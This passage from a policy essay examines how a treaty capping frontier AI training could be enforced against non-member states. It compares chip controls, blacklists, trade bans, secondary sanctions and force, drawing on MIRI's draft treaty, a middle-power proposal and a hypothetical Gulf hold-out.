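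A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI's help, because AI leaves little trace in a finished product. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced a similar problem. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible to ban goods that were made with these chemicals but did not contain them.

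Trager and colleagues' certification plan also excludes military AI, so a government could avoid it by calling a project military.

### Chips with conditions

The leading powers have more control over hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of their processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI argues that if China joined the United States and its allies, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. Members could therefore require anyone buying their chips to accept checks on where the chips were and what they were used for.

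A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such a check could show that a chip sold to Abu Dhabi had not gone to Shanghai, but not what the chip was computing.

Checking how chips are used takes more intrusive methods. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could work inside data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does, so a data centre with slow connections could answer customers' questions but not train large models.

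The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does comparable monitoring at more than 700 declared nuclear sites, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips are harder to monitor because they can switch to a forbidden task more easily than a reactor can. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a hostile government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and companies would worry about their secrets. Conditions on new sales would also do little at first to control chips that an outside country already had.

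### Blacklists

A blacklist makes ordinary business with a country harder without banning it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It cannot fine anyone, but banks treat customers from a listed country as risky, ask them for more documents and sometimes refuse them. An AI blacklist might warn banks, insurers and cloud companies about countries that do not supervise large training runs.

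In 2000 and 2001 FATF named 23 uncooperative jurisdictions, and by late 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws. An unfavourable assessment of the UAE came out in April 2020. FATF put the country on its milder "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024 after reforms. A listing should work especially well on a neutral hub that depends on its reputation, but the UAE's came almost two years after the assessment.

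Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years because they were already so isolated that blacklisting could do little more to them. Blacklists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, such as migrants who send money home. Some governments may pass the laws that assessors look for and then barely enforce them, as tax havens did when they signed treaties with one another.

### Trade bans

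The Montreal Protocol had a much stronger rule about outsiders. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them too. Each country that joined shrank the market outside, which made staying out less attractive. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. Non-members that could prove they met the treaty's limits were exempt from the trade ban, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

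The trade ban worked partly because companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Frontier AI has only partial substitutes, so a country that stays out would give up more by complying than a refrigerator maker did.

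MIRI recommends banning AI services from countries outside the treaty, partly to protect members' companies from rivals that save money on safety. The ban would leave members' customers with less choice and probably higher prices. Like other market pressure, it would not affect a developer with nothing to sell abroad.

### Secondary sanctions

Ordinary sanctions bar the sanctioning country's own citizens and companies from dealing with a target. Secondary sanctions also punish foreigners who do so, usually by cutting them off from that country's banks and customers. A German firm that supplied cooling equipment to a sanctioned data centre could lose its American business, even if the sale was legal in Germany.

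Iran is the clearest precedent. In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days to end various kinds of business there. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project, even though EU law forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. Like the banks that accepted American tax reporting rules, Total needed to keep its access to the United States.

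But Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil. An AI agreement that included China could close that kind of gap, since few companies could do without both the American and Chinese markets. Frequent sanctions, however, give other countries a reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar, and allies resent being told whom they may trade with. Sanctions also fail against a government that accepts the economic damage. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea continued its nuclear programme under severe sanctions.

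### Sabotage and force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival tries to build superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that countries will stop such a rival with cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical attacks on the data centres and their power supply. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A stand-off with a small hold-out would not be mutual, because the United States could wreck a Gulf data centre without fearing the same in return.

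Scher and colleagues list attacks on nuclear and other weapons programmes as precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. American bombing in 1998 damaged Iraqi weapons sites after Iraq obstructed inspectors. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The last case weighs against using force, because war followed in February 2026 and Iran then attacked data centres in the Gulf.

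An attack on a hold-out's data centers can kill people, start a war and destroy computers that hospitals and banks also use. It would be far too dangerous against a hold-out with nuclear weapons, such as Russia or India. It would also come too late if training has ended and someone has copied the weights to another country.

### Two draft treaties

MIRI's draft and *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* both use most of these tools. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China make an agreement first, then recruit or contain everyone else. In the other proposal, middle powers start the agreement and pressure the United States and China until both join.

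| Clause | MIRI's agreement | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and China lead | Any countries with at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| Limits on training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Set by a separate verification system, such as MIRI's Articles IV to IX |
| Chips for non-members | Sales presumed refused | Comprehensive export controls, which also cover AI software |
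| AI services from non-members | No automatic ban in the treaty text, though MIRI recommends one | Import restrictions |
| First penalties | Trade or economic sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | Stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions |
| Later penalties | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Broad embargoes, then full economic isolation; self-defence in extreme cases |
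| Who acts | Any member with credible evidence | All members together, at red lines announced in advance |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above a hundredth of California's threshold, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be illegal above 10²³ operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. Because better algorithms make any compute limit less effective, the draft also bans research into more efficient training and lets the treaty's technical body tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days.

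According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others against outsiders, but would not have to punish outsiders themselves. Singapore could therefore join without imposing sanctions, but it could not help a hold-out get around other countries' sanctions. Members would also have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or supervising banned research anywhere, so an engineer could not avoid the ban by going to a country outside the treaty.

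The middle-power proposal relies more on joint action. If all members impose the same penalty at the same red line, the target has to spread its retaliation across all of them. The two 20 percent conditions are meant to make the coalition powerful enough before it confronts anyone. The EU, Britain, Japan and India would together meet both. Without India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, a group of rich countries would struggle to reach the population threshold.

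Such a coalition could have leverage if it included the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply machines and memory that AI chips depend on. But its members rely on American software, energy and military protection. Washington could offer one of them a better deal or threaten it separately, and losing an important supplier would weaken the rest. The proposal concedes that even economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it is close to total victory. The coalition therefore seems better suited to making the leading powers negotiate early than to stopping them once they are near that point.

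Under MIRI's treaty, a Gulf state could either accept rules that two other governments had written or face their restrictions. It could be a founder of the middle-power coalition, and its money would make it a valuable one.

### If a Gulf state declined

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and apply the ban to their own companies wherever they operate. They choose this limit because MIRI's lower one is not politically feasible. A hypothetical Gulf state refuses to join. It has a 200-megawatt data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. American companies control 80,000 of the chips, and a state-owned company controls the other 20,000.

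At 40 percent of their top speed, the state company's chips need 58 days to reach the limit and about 19 months to do ten times as much. If the government seized the American companies' chips too, these times would fall to 12 days and just under four months.

In the first week, the American companies stop any large training runs, because American law still binds them. Washington and Beijing halt new chip deliveries and offer the state guaranteed access to their models if it joins. These steps don't affect the 20,000 chips already running. Inspectors could slow or stop those chips only if the original sales contracts or export licences allowed it.

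By the end of the second month, the state company could have completed a training run at the limit, and any further computation would exceed it. Certification would have barely begun, with assessors still reading the country's laws. A blacklist would not appear that year if it took as long as FATF's usually does. A trade ban could start sooner, but it would cost the state little if the new model had no foreign customers yet.

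Secondary sanctions would matter more. If they followed the Iranian timetable, foreign banks and suppliers would leave over the first three to six months. The company would struggle to pay foreign engineers and replace broken equipment. After a year its larger run would be only 63 percent complete, even if every chip had worked without interruption. Sanctions and chip controls could therefore stop that run, but would be too slow to prevent the smaller one.

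If the state seized the American chips, it could finish the larger run before the sanctions took full effect. But the owners might be able to disable their systems first, and no foreign company would trust the state with a data centre again. A seizure would also look like a rush to build a dangerous model, which is the situation most likely to provoke sabotage or an air strike. If Washington did attack, it would be attacking a country that may host American troops.

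The state would probably settle long before that. Its oil income, banks and security are worth more to it than one model, and the leading powers could let it join on respectable terms. The danger would be greater if its leaders believed that one successful training run would make them immune to all later pressure.

The leading powers might also give up the limit instead of enforcing it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-member that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. It must then build a data centre to house them, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can restart their own work in time to stay ahead. Four months' notice would be too slow in the invented case, because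 the data centre already exists.

MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. A member must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If members obeyed, these rules would stop one hold-out from prompting a rush of withdrawals. But a leading power might break the treaty if it feared the hold-out, and a government might never sign if it expected to need a way out. Finke's clause would make the treaty easier to join, but it would also let one determined hold-out cause the treaty to collapse.

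### Two powers deciding for everyone

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a country that has not consented to it, so the Gulf state in the example would have broken no promise. The leading powers may refuse to sell it chips, since no country has a right to buy them, but they would need a legal justification to bomb its data centre. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack. MIRI's draft stretches this to pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence, and the middle-power proposal would treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. Many governments would reject both readings, especially while experts disagree about how dangerous the research is.

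The UN Security Council could provide a better legal basis, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2006 it imposed binding sanctions on North Korea, which had left the nuclear treaty. The United States and China have permanent seats, but so do Russia, Britain and France, and any of the five could veto a resolution.

Countries that joined MIRI's agreement would have little power over it either. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council and could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member country. Surprise inspections would need both governments' consent, so either could block one on its own soil. The council would also review military action afterward, but under the current draft it could not rule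 against an American strike without an American vote.

Scher and colleagues defend this structure because it reflects who has power over AI, and argue that a small council can decide quickly. They would allow other countries to join it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. A Gulf government could reasonably suspect that the strictest checks would again apply to every country except the two that wrote the rules.

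A country that builds dangerous AI imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so whether it should be restricted cannot depend only on its own consent. The leading powers would have a stronger case if they accepted the same inspections first and gave other countries real votes. They could also follow the Montreal Protocol and exempt non-members that prove they are keeping to the limit. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set out when development could safely resume. Countries outside the agreement would then have less reason to fear that the limit was meant to keep them behind permanently.

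### Pressure and secret projects

Threats may also lead a government to hide its work instead of stopping it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government pursued nuclear weapons through a larger, secret programme. Inspectors discovered much of it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be very difficult to find. If a government hid 1,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would need about eight years to do 10²⁶ operations, but only a month to do 10²⁴. A strict limit like MIRI's is therefore much easier to break in secret than a loose one. That is why the draft requires members to track chips even in small clusters, but a country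 that stayed out would not have to let anyone count its chips.

Pressure can cause other problems. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers left behind by AI might turn to China for help, restrict the supply of chip-making machines or even sabotage data centres. If China had joined the United States in limiting AI, these countries could no longer turn to it for help, and a desperate government might find secrecy or sabotage more attractive.

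After the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites, governments may also fear that a list of data centres given to inspectors could be used to choose targets. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists that works against nuclear weapons, lists attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities among the signs that international law is weakening. It also reports growing political support for nuclear weapons in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and East Asia, though the attacks did not necessarily cause that support.

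*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. For a country that stays out, assurance could mean a public promise that nobody would attack or sanction a data centre while inspectors had full access to it. MIRI's draft goes some way towards this, since it would require a country that used force to state its conditions for stopping and to stop once they were met. A promise made before any attack would do more to persuade a government to admit inspectors, but the leading powers would have to keep it even when they disliked that government for other reasons.
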